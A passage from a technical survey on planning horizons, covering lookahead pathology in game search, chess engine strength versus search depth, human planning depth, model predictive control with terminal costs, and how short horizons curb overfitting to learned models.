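|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 92.2% |
| 8 | 56.2% | 95.9% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

In Pearl's game, an agent that can't search almost to the end does best with the cheapest search. A shorter planning horizon improves the result, even though the agent's model of the game is perfect. (An agent that has learned its model from little data has a further reason to keep its search short.)

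Nau suggested that chess avoids the pathology because it resembles the incremental game. A single move usually changes a position only a little, so strong positions tend to lead to other strong positions. Others have proposed different explanations. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (2013) ran a program with two evaluation functions. Play was pathological with the function that detected wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not with the one that detected them at various levels, as a chess program can when it finds an early checkmate. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) found that the pathology disappears in a model with real-valued evaluations and suitably modelled errors.

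These explanations are compatible. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) summarises later work by Nau and others, which found pathology to be strongest in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluation function with few distinct values. Chess has many moves per position, so it is probably protected by the similarity between neighbouring positions and by evaluation functions with many distinct values. In *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues still found situations in two chess endgames where looking further ahead led to worse decisions.

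### How much strength a deeper search adds

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. Ratings are comparable only within the same pool of players.

Recent measurements come from Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, who trained a small neural network for two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The network suggests moves and estimates the value of positions. It guides a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks further along promising lines than along others, so the amount of search is measured in visits to positions and not in half-moves. Braun rated the program by playing it against the chess engine Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits:

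| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first hundred searches add more than the next 9,900 combined. Some of the slowdown may come from how Braun ran the two largest searches, which explored several lines at once without waiting for each other's results. But tests of other engines also show diminishing returns. In rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, the engine Komodo Dragon 2.5 played against itself with different amounts of time. Doubling the time from one second to two added 55 points, and the next three doublings added 47, 44 and 34. Stockfish 14 gained less overall, and its gains were less regular.

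### Playing without search

A program can also do the searching in advance and train a network on the results. Ruoss and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning for each of 15 billion moves from 10 million human games. Computing these estimates would have taken a single computer about 8,864 days. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the estimates. The network scores every legal move and plays the highest-scoring one, without examining any replies. Few positions in a new game appeared in its training data, so it can't rely on memory.

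The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there. It also scored 2,299 in a tournament among programs. The value network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, scored 2,418 looking only one half-move ahead and 2,858 with 400 searches per move. Stockfish 16, with 1.5 seconds per position, scored 2,935. So searching during the game still helps, even when the network has learned from a great deal of earlier search.

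Some researchers say these networks have grandmaster strength. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested the networks in long games. The best engines that use search are far stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, from a list based on longer games between programs.

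Miłosz and colleagues started from Leela's Chessformer, which they consider the strongest network that plays without search, and trained it further on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on 100,000 chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and on problems with a checkmate in four moves from 77% to 81%. Its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. A version they trained only on puzzles improved most at tactics but lost roughly 260 Elo points, so playing well evidently takes more than finding a winning combination when one exists.

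Without search, a network can miss moves that a very short search would find. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a position in which White can checkmate in one move. A Leela network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. The researchers traced the error to the network giving too much weight to defence. A program that looked one half-move ahead and knew the rules for checkmate would find the mate.

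### How far people look ahead

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether expert players see further ahead or just recognise more patterns. Chess is too complicated for researchers to model each player's choices accurately, so *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions, too many to memorise.

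The researchers modelled each player as a program that evaluates positions by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and searches promising lines of play first. The program also overlooks some patterns at random, to represent lapses of attention. In games between 40 people, the model predicted about 41% of moves correctly, far above chance. They defined planning depth as the length of the best line that the fitted model finds, counting both players' moves.

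In the main experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their ratings rose by 90 points in total. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention, and estimated that slightly worse evaluation of positions lowered ratings by about 7. In data from 1,000 users of a mobile app, planning depth and attention improved over the first 100 games. These users also got better at evaluating positions, but they had started out worse at it than the people in the laboratory.

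The estimated depth of four to six moves is higher than players' own accounts and earlier studies suggest. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that the model plans the later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after its choice is settled. When they made the model stop searching earlier, the estimated depth fell but still increased with expertise, so the increase is more reliable than the exact number of moves.

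How far ahead people need to plan also varies with the task. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, people traced routes on a grid to collect gems without visiting any point twice. In some puzzles they could go to the nearest gem each time, but in others this led to a dead end and they had to plan as many as eight gems ahead.

Players who plan more deeply may also be better at recognising patterns. In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that matter for evaluating a position. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognising these patterns quickly leaves more time to look ahead.

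In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They planned further ahead when they had more time, but they didn't play any better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns with the longest time limit, which cancelled out the benefit of the extra planning.

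## Steering an unstable system with a short planning window

Engineers steer chemical plants, vehicles and robots with model predictive control, also called receding-horizon control. The agent measures the state of the system, finds the sequence of controls that scores best over the next N steps (the planning window), applies the first control, and then measures and plans again. The horizon is "receding" because the end of the window moves one step later each time the agent acts. A chess program works similarly when it plays only the first move of the line it has found, waits for the reply and searches again.

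Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, traces model predictive control to the 1960s and 1970s and notes that the chess program AlphaZero has a very similar design. A short search only makes a chess program play less well, but in an unstable system, where errors grow unless corrected, too short a planning window can make the control fail altogether.

### A state that doubles

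A broom balanced upright on one hand falls faster the further it leans. In a simple version, the lean x doubles at every step and the agent adds a control u, so the next lean is 2x + u. Each step adds a penalty of x² + u² for leaning and effort. The agent knows all this exactly, nothing else disturbs the broom, and later penalties count as much as early ones. The only restriction is that the agent ignores whatever happens beyond its planning window.

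With N = 1, the agent minimises x² + u². A control only affects the next state, which lies outside the window, so the agent does nothing and the lean doubles at each step. With N = 2, the second control in the plan is zero for the same reason, and the agent chooses the first to minimise x² + u² + (2x + u)². This gives u = −x, which leaves the lean unchanged, so the agent faces the same problem and makes the same choice at every step.

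Longer windows follow from Bellman's equation, with costs in place of rewards. Let Pⱼx² be the lowest possible cost of j steps that start from x, so that P₀ = 0. Then:

Pⱼ₊₁x² = min over u of [ x² + u² + Pⱼ(2x + u)² ]

The best control is u = −2Pⱼx / (1 + Pⱼ), and the next state is 2x / (1 + Pⱼ). Substituting these gives a rule for the numbers alone, which engineers call a Riccati recursion:

Pⱼ₊₁ = 1 + 4Pⱼ / (1 + Pⱼ)

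Starting from 0, the recursion produces 1, 3, 4, 4.2 and 4.231, and approaches 2 + √5, or 4.236. An agent with a window of n steps uses Pₙ₋₁ to value the next state. If its control is always −kx and each step multiplies the state by f, its total cost is (1 + k²)x² / (1 − f²), if f is below 1. For n = 3, this is 3.25x² / 0.75, or 4.33x².

| Window | Value of the next state, per unit squared | Control | Next state | Total cost | Excess over the optimum |
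|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2x | unlimited | unlimited |
| 2 | 1 | −x | x | unlimited | unlimited |
| 3 | 3 | −1.5x | 0.5x | 4.333x² | 2.3% |
| 4 | 4 | −1.6x | 0.4x | 4.238x² | 0.05% |
| 5 | 4.2 | −1.615x | 0.385x | 4.236x² | 0.001% |
| No limit | 4.236 | −1.618x | 0.382x | 4.236x² | 0 |

With N = 1, a lean of 1 degree grows on paper to 1,024 degrees after ten steps. With N = 2 it is still 1 degree, and with N = 3 it is below a thousandth of a degree. Planning a third step turns failure into near-optimal control. A fourth step saves another 2%, and a fifth saves almost nothing.

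The agent also has to replan after every step. The three-step plan takes the lean from x to 0.5x, holds it there for a step, and then applies no control, so the lean returns to x. An agent that carried out the whole plan before replanning would repeat this cycle forever. If it carried out the first two controls of each plan, it would steady the broom at a total cost of 5x², compared with 4.33x² when replanning after every step.

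How long the window must be depends on the penalties as well as on how fast the system diverges. If the penalty on control is 100u² instead of u², the agent must plan at least six steps ahead for the lean to shrink at all. With a shorter window, the penalty for a proper correction outweighs the damage the agent can foresee. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two state variables, one of which doubles at each step and has the same control penalty. The shortest window that works there is also six steps.

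### Bounding the loss

For most systems nobody can compute the optimal cost, so engineers look for guarantees that don't require it. Pannek and Worthmann (2011), in *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints*, use one that compares successive plans. Let V(x) be the cost of the best N-step plan from state x. Suppose that, at every step, V falls by at least a fraction α of the cost the agent has just paid, with α between 0 and 1. Then:

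α × (actual total cost) ≤ optimal total cost

The result assumes that the model is exact, that costs are positive everywhere except at the target, and that from every permitted state some control leads to another permitted state. The conclusion that the system settles at the target also assumes that costs grow suitably with distance from it.

With N = 3, the broom's planned cost falls from 4x² to x² in one step, a drop of 3x², while the agent incurs a cost of 3.25x². So α is 3/3.25, or 0.923, and the total cost can be at most 8.3% above the optimum. It is actually 2.3% above. With N = 2, the planned cost never falls, so the bound gives no guarantee.

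A planning window can steer the system to its target even if it fails this test. In one of Pannek and Worthmann's examples, a three-step window fails from some starting states, although the system moves quickly to its target. A four-step window passes from every starting state they tried, while an earlier analysis had guaranteed success only for windows of five or more steps. When they compared plans two steps apart instead of one, they proved that a three-step window is enough.

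For problems with discounted costs, Pan, Castellano and Mallada (2026), in *Data-Driven MPC with Adaptively Sampled Non-Expert Demonstrations*, derive a sufficient planning window from the discount factor and two constants. Suppose the first step always accounts for at least half the planned cost, and the optimal cost from the end of a plan never exceeds the optimal cost from its start. By their inequality, an agent then needs at most 30 steps to stay within about 11% of the optimum if the discount factor is 0.9, and at most 308 if it is 0.99. In the broom example, which has no discounting, three steps are enough to get within 2.3%.

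### Putting a price on the end of the plan

A planning window is too short when the agent puts no penalty on the state at its end. Adding a terminal cost fixes this by penalizing the final state to account for everything that happens later. A chess program's evaluation function serves the same purpose.

If the agent with a one-step window adds a terminal cost K(2x + u)², it chooses u = −2Kx / (1 + K), and the lean shrinks whenever K is above 1. With K = 3, it behaves exactly like an agent with a three-step window and no terminal cost, and with the correct value, K = 4.236, it behaves optimally.

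Overestimating K is much safer than underestimating it. A value of 10 is more than twice the correct one, but raises the total cost by only 5%. A value of 100 raises it by 16%, and even an arbitrarily large value raises it by no more than about 18%. If K is 1 or less, the agent never steadies the broom. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that an arbitrary terminal weight is not automatically a correct long-term model, but in this example a rough weight is good enough if it errs on the high side.

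Rollout is one way to get a reasonable K: it uses the cost of any policy that works. The crudest such policy for the broom is to cancel the lean at once with u = −2x. Its total cost is 5x², 18% more than the optimum. If the agent uses this figure as its terminal cost and plans a single step, its total cost is 4.25x², only 0.3% above the optimum. Bertsekas explains the improvement by showing that planning with a terminal cost is equivalent to one step of Newton's method, an equation-solving procedure whose error, once small, is roughly squared at each step.

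In *Performance Bounds of Model Predictive Control*, Li, Karapetyan and colleagues (2022) prove a bound on how much a bad terminal cost can hurt performance, and the bound shrinks as the window gets longer. It applies to linear systems with quadratic costs, an exact model and no limits on states or controls. It also requires that planning one more step before applying the terminal cost never makes the total higher than the terminal cost alone. For the broom, this means that K is at least 4.236. The excess cost is then at most 0.146ᴺ × (K − 4.236)x², so each extra step divides the bound by about seven.

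If the control u can't exceed 1 in size, no agent can save a broom whose lean is above 1, because even the strongest correction leaves it leaning further than before. A common safeguard is to require every plan to end in a region from which a known controller can take over safely, but such a region is often hard to find. Perez and colleagues avoid the need for one by multiplying the cost of the last few steps of the window by λ. Under their assumptions, the total cost is then at most λ times the optimum for a certain set of starting states. In their example, which has a sixteen-step window, λ must be at least 1.31. Raising it to 10,000 guarantees stability from many more starting states, but a cost bound of 10,000 times the optimum is too loose to be of much use.

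### Accepting any control that is worth its cost

Like a minimax program, all these agents satisfice by finding the best plan in a simplified problem. Goodrich, Stirling and Frost (1998), in *A Theory of Satisficing Decisions and Control*, put a standard of acceptability into the choice of control itself. They separate the agent's basic goal, such as bringing the state to zero, from what it spends on the way, such as fuel. For each control u, a function A(u), called accuracy, measures how well u serves the goal. Another function L(u), called liability, measures its cost or risk. The designer scales both so that each adds up to 1 over all available controls. A control is satisficing if:

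A(u) ≥ b · L(u)

The index of rejectivity, b, sets how much benefit the agent demands for a given cost, so a higher b rules out more controls. If b is 1 or less, at least one control always passes, because the benefit and cost functions have the same total and benefit therefore can't be below cost everywhere.

*Satisficing Revisited* (Goodrich, Stirling and Boer, 1999) generalizes Simon's satisficing by replacing his single aspiration level for all options with a standard that depends on each option's own cost. In the paper's example, a driver follows a slow car for miles on an empty road. Overtaking would be better, but following is still worth its cost, so the driver has no pressing reason to change.

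Often many controls are satisficing. Goodrich and colleagues first discard any control that another one beats on accuracy or liability without being worse on the other measure. The agent may take any satisficing control that remains, but a natural choice is the one with the largest A(u) − b · L(u), which they call the most discriminating control.

This last choice matters a great deal for the broom. Suppose the agent looks one step ahead from x = 1. Let accuracy be proportional to 4 − (2 + u)², the amount by which the control reduces the square of the next state, and liability to u². Only controls between −2 and 0 are worth considering, since a stronger push would overshoot. With b = 1, the rule accepts every control from 0 to −1.33, including −0.5, which lets the lean grow to 1.5. Lowering b doesn't help, because small corrections have so little liability for the accuracy they gain that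 the rule always accepts them.

The most discriminating control is −2 / (1 + 2b). With b = 1, it is −0.67, and the broom falls. With b = 0.1, it is −1.67, the same control the agent chose with a terminal weight of 5, and the loss is 0.3%. For this choice of accuracy and liability, picking b is equivalent to picking a terminal weight of 1/(2b). The agent steadies the broom only if b is below 0.5, and the optimal value is 0.118. The agent therefore still needs some knowledge of the long run to choose b.

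Goodrich and colleagues got good results in their own tests. On an unstable linear system with two state variables, a satisficing controller that looked one step ahead performed about 4% worse than the optimal controller. They also tested a boat that had to reach an island as quickly as possible through currents that varied by location. The one-step controller didn't find the faster current on the other side of an axis. A two-step controller did, and its journey took about 17% longer than the fastest possible one. With a high b, the boat overshot the island and had to turn back, and with a very low b, it made too little use of the current.

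They prove that the most discriminating control is the same as the optimal one when the problem has no randomness, the planning horizon reaches the end of the task, and the task is either to hold a state near its target at quadratic cost or to finish in minimum time. For quadratic costs, b must also undo the scaling of accuracy and liability, so that the two add up to the original total cost. Their proof covers systems with a single control.

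These conditions remove the short horizon that made satisficing attractive, so the theorem is more a check on the method's consistency than a reason to use it. A better reason is the method's performance on a pendulum on a cart, whose mass drifted at random. The controller swung the pendulum from hanging down to upright and kept it there, even though computing the optimal controls would have required knowing the mass at every future moment.

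### How short a window is enough in practice

Hamze, Houshmand and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks*, found a threshold as sharp as the one for the broom. They simulated a lorry on a three-lane motorway, with steps of 0.4 seconds and other vehicles that reacted to it. The lorry crashed in 86 of 100 episodes with a one-step window and no terminal cost, but never crashed with a two-step window.

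They then trained a neural network by trial and error to estimate the long-run cost of each traffic situation, and used its estimates as the terminal cost:

| Window | Crashes, no terminal cost | Cost per step, no terminal cost | Crashes, learned terminal cost | Cost per step, learned terminal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 234,519 | 0% | 1,475 |
| 2 | 0% | 1,769 | 0% | 585 |
| 3 | 0% | 830 | 0% | 329 |
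| 4 | 0% | 1,259 | 0% | 979 |
| 5 | 0% | 754 | 1% | 1,872 |

Planning three steps ahead with the learned terminal cost worked better than planning five steps ahead without it, and a longer window wasn't always better. Costs varied widely between episodes, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Each three-step decision took longer, at 92 milliseconds against 17.5 for a plain five-step one, because it required evaluating the network. Both were fast enough for the lorry.

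Rollout worked less well for the lorry than for the broom. Hamze and colleagues simulated a simple driving policy for ten steps beyond the window and used its cost as the terminal cost. With a one-step window, the lorry still crashed in 39% of episodes, and simulating twenty steps instead of ten raised this to 43%. The simulated traffic didn't behave like the traffic the lorry met, so the estimates were too optimistic.

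A terminal cost matters most when the important consequences come long after the action. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues, 2026) simulated a tomato greenhouse in which heating and lighting cost money now, while the fruit takes 40 to 60 days to develop. Planning that far ahead with the detailed model would take far too much computation, so the controller looked one hour ahead. A learned policy supplied a terminal cost and a region in which each plan had to end. On 25 weather records not used to train the policy, the controller performed 80% better than one with the same window but no terminal cost or end region, and 54% better than the learned policy alone. Each test covered only one day, so the gain over a whole season is uncertain.

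*GP–RL–MPC* (2026) reports that a learned terminal cost likewise reduced the squared tracking error by 77% to 86% in five training runs, with the planning window unchanged.

In other problems, a short planning window can be enough without a terminal cost. *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (2026) simulates a government that adjusts restrictions over 149 days to balance health against economic damage. Windows from 7 to 70 days gave total costs within 0.15% of each other, with the lowest at 35 days.

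A longer window can even hurt performance when the agent can't solve the planning problem exactly, because each added step is another control to choose. In *Consensus-Based Optimization of Path-Integral Free Energy for Model Predictive Control* (2026), the best window depended on both the task and the method of searching for a plan. For a robot arm, two of the methods achieved their lowest cost with five steps, the shortest window tested. Errors in the model also affect which window is best. *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems* (2023) derives a bound suggesting that the best window may be either a single step or unlimited, depending on whether the model or the terminal cost is less accurate.

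## Planning with a model learned from little data

The controllers in the broom example had an exact model of how the broom moved, so planning further ahead never made them worse. An agent that learns its model from experience gets some of the model's probabilities wrong, and the further ahead it plans, the more it relies on them. The simplest way to use such a model is certainty-equivalence planning, in which the agent treats its estimates as exact and finds the best policy for them.

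Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that an agent whose model is learned from little data can get a better policy by planning over a shorter horizon than the one used to evaluate the policy, even with unlimited computation. They represented each horizon by a discount factor. The problem fixes the evaluation discount factor, and the agent chooses the planning discount factor. By a common convention, a discount factor γ corresponds to a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.99 gives 100 steps and 0.5 gives two.

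### Sam's first four weekends

Suppose Sam knows the rewards for partying and relaxing but not how they affect his health. He has tried each action once in each state, so he estimates each probability from a single weekend. If he partied while healthy and fell ill, his model puts the chance of staying healthy after a party at zero, although the true chance is 70%.

The evaluation discount factor is 0.8, as before. Averaging over all sixteen combinations of outcomes gives these losses for a Sam who starts healthy:

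| Planning discount factor | Average loss with one observation of each action in each state | Loss with exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.18 | 4.18 |
| 0.4 | 2.25 | 4.18 |
| 0.8 | 2.62 | 0 |

Sam should plan with 0.8 if he knows the exact probabilities, and planning with 0.4 then leads to the worst policy, but with one observation each, 0.4 is the best of the three. Sam correctly decides to relax when sick in 45% of cases at both 0.4 and 0.8, but at 0.4 he is less likely to relax by mistake when healthy. With 0.8, he makes this mistake whenever he fell ill after the party and stayed well after the quiet weekend, which has a probability of 28.5%. With 0.4, he makes it only 13% of the time, because the misleading sample has less weight against the extra reward for partying now.

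### Why a longer horizon invites overfitting

Jiang and colleagues compare this mistake to overfitting in statistics, where a flexible model fits the noise in a small sample. (Simple investment rules can beat estimated optimal portfolios for a similar reason.) In planning, flexibility depends on how many policies could turn out to be optimal. For fixed rewards, the class Π(γ) contains every policy that is optimal for some set of transition probabilities when the planning discount factor is γ.

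For Sam's rewards, this class contains only "always party" if γ is below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.375, it also contains the policy of partying when healthy and relaxing when sick. Above 0.375, it contains all four policies, so an unlucky sample can lead Sam to choose any of them.

Jiang and colleagues proved that this happens in general:

- If γ is 0 and no state has a tie for the highest reward, Π(γ) contains exactly one policy.
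- If γ ≤ γ′, every policy in Π(γ) is also in Π(γ′).
- If some states offer a higher maximum reward than others, then for γ close enough to 1, Π(γ) contains at least A^(S−2) policies, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions.

With ten states and two actions, the last result gives at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

The proof that the classes are nested uses a slower version of each world, in which the state stays the same with probability α at each step and otherwise changes as before. If α = (1 − γ/γ′)/(1 − γ), every policy's value under γ′ in the slower world is its value under γ in the original world multiplied by (1 − γ)/(1 − γ′). The ranking of the policies doesn't change, so any policy that is optimal for γ in the original world is optimal for γ′ in the slower one. For γ = 0.4 and γ′ = 0.8, for example, α is 5/6 and all values triple.

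To establish the count of 256, the proof constructs a world to suit almost any policy. The agent can stay forever in either of two states, one with the highest reward and one with a lower reward. From every other state, the policy's action leads to the highest-reward state, and any other action leads to the lower-reward one. A sufficiently patient agent will therefore follow the policy.

### A bound on the loss

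Suppose the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R, and has seen n outcomes of every action in every state. Write γₑ for the evaluation discount factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from the worst starting state is at most:

R · (γₑ − γ) / [(1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)] + [2R / (1 − γ)²] · √( ln(2 · S · A · |Π(γ)| / δ) / 2n )

The first term bounds what the agent loses by undervaluing later rewards, and it falls to zero as γ rises to γₑ. The second bounds what the agent loses through errors in the model. It grows with γ, partly because Π(γ) gets larger, and shrinks as the agent gathers data. The sum can therefore be lowest at an intermediate γ, and this γ rises as n increases. Jiang and colleagues also proved a similar bound for agents that have to estimate the rewards, using a different measure of complexity. They showed by experiment, but did not prove, that this measure rises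 with γ.

The bound is very loose. With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90R, while no policy can lose more than 100R. For ten states and two actions, getting the bound below 100R with 95% confidence could take more than 2,700 observations of each action in each state. With 25 observations of each, the bound is lowest at γ = 0, where it is 99.7R. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the bound is lowest at the full discount factor only with more than 900,000 samples. The theorem explains why the best planning horizon might grow with the data, but it isn't useful for calculating that horizon.

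Arumugam and colleagues also estimated the size of Π(γ) by generating random transition probabilities until they found no new optimal policies. The count rose gradually from 1 to about 20 as γ increased, so lowering γ a little removes only a few policies. Even the highest count is far below 256, presumably because most policies in the theorem's count are optimal only under very unusual transition probabilities.

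### Tests on random problems

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. Each action in each state could lead to five next states, and average rewards were between 0 and 1. For each problem and each data set size (5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories), they created 1,000 data sets. Each trajectory was ten steps of random actions from a random start. The agent estimated the rewards and transition probabilities from the data, then found the exact optimal policy for its estimates. They evaluated the policies with a discount factor of 0.99.

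The planning discount factor with the lowest loss averaged about 0.4 for the smallest data sets and about 0.65 for the largest. By the usual conversion, these values mean planning roughly two and three steps ahead, although a hundred steps counted. In nearly all the problems, the best discount factor tended to rise with the amount of data. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment with new random problems and found the same pattern.

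The effect is well established for problems of this kind, but short horizons do little harm in random problems. Every action scatters the agent over half the states, so a bad choice rarely leads to lasting trouble. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) measured how much value agents lose by planning over a short horizon in 10,000 similar problems with exact models. Even agents that ignored the future lost only a few per cent of the best value on average. The same short-sightedness would have toppled the broom, so a best horizon of two or three steps shouldn't be expected in other kinds of problem.

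The agent can choose a planning discount factor by cross-validation. It splits its data into three parts, plans with a model learned from two of them, and evaluates the policy in a model learned from the third, using the evaluation discount factor. It repeats this with each part held out in turn and picks the planning discount factor with the best average. In 10,000 random problems, this method came close to the best fixed discount factor for each amount of data, while no single fixed value did well for every amount. Jiang and colleagues warn that the method can be biased when data is scarce. A model learned from a few observations looks less random than the world is, which can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

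### When computation takes the place of data

An agent with an exact model can face the same problem if the model is too large to solve. In RockSample, a robot explores a grid and collects valuable rocks, using a sensor that sometimes misidentifies them. Jiang and colleagues used a planner called UCT, which simulates many possible futures from the current situation and chooses an action based on the results. The simulator is exact, but a limited number of simulations gives only a rough estimate of what will happen, as a small data set does.

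Planning depth ranged up to about 20 steps, in a task that usually takes hundreds. With 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulated trajectories per decision, an intermediate depth always gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories. Searching deeper than this lowered the reward because it spread a fixed number of simulations over more possible futures, so the agent learned less about each. The shorter search also saved time, but this did not contribute to its higher score.

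### What a lower discount factor does to the model

Reducing the planning discount factor has the same effect as changing the model in a particular way. Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, proved that an agent that plans with γ instead of γₑ chooses the same policy as one that plans with γₑ but replaces each estimated distribution over next states with a mixture:

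(1 − ε) · (estimated distribution) + ε · (shared distribution), where ε = (γₑ − γ)/γₑ

The shared distribution can be any distribution, as long as it is the same for every action in every state. The agent therefore plans as if its action at each step has probability ε of making no difference to what comes next. When Sam plans with 0.4 instead of 0.8, ε is 0.5. If the shared distribution gives health and sickness equal chances, his estimates of 0% and 100% become 25% and 75%, which are more sensible after a single weekend.

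However, ε doesn't depend on how much the agent knows about each action. In Sam's case, the mixture amounts to adding one imaginary observation for every real one. An action he has tried a thousand times gets a thousand imaginary observations, though it needs correction least, and an action he has tried once gets only one. Rathnam and colleagues found that this leads to poor results when the agent has tried some actions much more often than others. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise reports that the effectiveness of a lower discount factor depends on even coverage of the data and on how quickly the process forgets its starting state.

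Adding a fixed number of imaginary observations avoids this problem. If Sam adds one imaginary weekend of each outcome to each estimate and then plans with the full 0.8, his average loss is 2.30, nearly as good as the 2.25 he gets by planning with 0.4. The imaginary weekends matter less as real ones accumulate. In Rathnam and colleagues' simulations, a fixed correction of this kind worked better than a lower discount factor in every environment.

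They also derived a separate ε for each action in each state, chosen to minimise the expected squared error of the estimated probabilities. For partying while healthy, with a true 70% chance of staying well, this ε is 5.25/(5.25 + n) after n parties, or 84% after one party and 5% after a hundred. The formula requires the true probabilities, which the agent doesn't know, so it has to use its estimates instead. The method still did better than using a single ε for all states and actions.

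### Other ways to restrain the planner

A shorter horizon is only one way to reduce the number of policies an agent can choose from. Arumugam and colleagues proved that, for any restricted set of policies, the agent's loss is at most the loss of the best policy in the set plus twice the largest gap, across the set, between a policy's value in the learned model and its value in the real world. Adding policies to the set never raises the first term or lowers the second.

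They tried two other restrictions. In the first, the agent plans on the assumption that it will take a random action a fixed fraction of the time, which makes it harder to tailor a plan to errors in the model. On random problems of the same kind, an intermediate fraction was best, and the best fraction fell as the data increased. Random actions make the distant future less predictable, so this may be another way of shortening the horizon.

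The second restriction was on the size of the neural network that represented the policy. In Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent has to land a spacecraft gently, policies were trained in a model learned from 40,000 recorded episodes. Larger networks kept doing better in the learned model, but in the actual simulation performance got worse beyond about 250 units. With the agent's planning horizon unchanged, a simpler policy gave some protection against errors in the model.

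### Adjusting the horizon to the model's accuracy

A model may be reliable in some places and useless in others. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) let the planning horizon vary from state to state. Their agent learns values from experience and uses its model to look several steps ahead when it updates them. After each real step, it measures the distance between the predicted next state and the actual one. From these distances it learns to predict how much error will build up over the next h steps, using the same method it would use to predict rewards. Where it expects more error, it gives longer lookaheads less weight.

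One experiment used a maze of four rooms and a model that was perfect in three of them and completely wrong in the fourth. An agent with a fixed lookahead failed to learn because errors from the fourth room spread to its other estimates. An agent that adapted its lookahead planned far ahead where the model was accurate and less far where it was wrong. It did better than both the fixed-lookahead agent and an agent that didn't use a model.

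Experience with similar problems can also justify a longer horizon. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that faces a series of related tasks with little data on each. The agent combines its estimates for the current task with an average over earlier ones. In an illustration with ten states and two actions, giving more weight to an accurate average lowered the loss and raised the best planning discount factor. Their bound on the average loss falls as the agent completes more tasks and is lower when the tasks are more alike, so they recommend increasing the discount factor slowly.

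Training AI agents to carry out long tasks by typing commands involves a related trade-off. According to *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), longer training examples cover the later stages of a task, but behaviour in those stages is more varied and harder to learn from limited data.

### When the agent can't see the whole state

An agent loses less by planning over a short horizon when its actions have little influence on what happens next. If its actions don't affect the next state at all, it loses nothing by looking only one step ahead. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a website whose recommendations don't affect how visitors respond to later ones. They proved a bound on the loss, and this bound falls as actions have less influence and as states become closer in value.

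They argue that an agent that distinguishes fewer states often needs a shorter planning horizon too. They took random problems with ten states each, merged the states into eight, six, four, two or one, and calculated the discount factor above which the best policy no longer changes. This threshold tended to fall as they merged more states. When only one state was left, an agent that ignored the future did as well as any other.

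These calculations describe the merged model, which assumes that the agent's actions don't affect how often each hidden state occurs. That assumption can be badly wrong, because a smaller alphabet can hide an action's long-term effects. If Sam can't tell health from sickness and treats them as equally likely, partying appears to bring 6 per weekend and relaxing 3.5, so he parties whatever his planning horizon. But always relaxing is better, because it keeps him healthy more often.

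Lefebvre and Durand also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors from 0 to 0.98. With accurate sensors, the highest discount factor worked best. With slightly noisy sensors, a lower one could do better, and with very noisy sensors, no agent learned the task. They trained only ten agents for each combination, and these agents learned by trial and error instead of planning with a model. The experiment suggests that noise can favour a shorter horizon, but it doesn't test overfitting in a planner.

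### Limits of the case for short horizons

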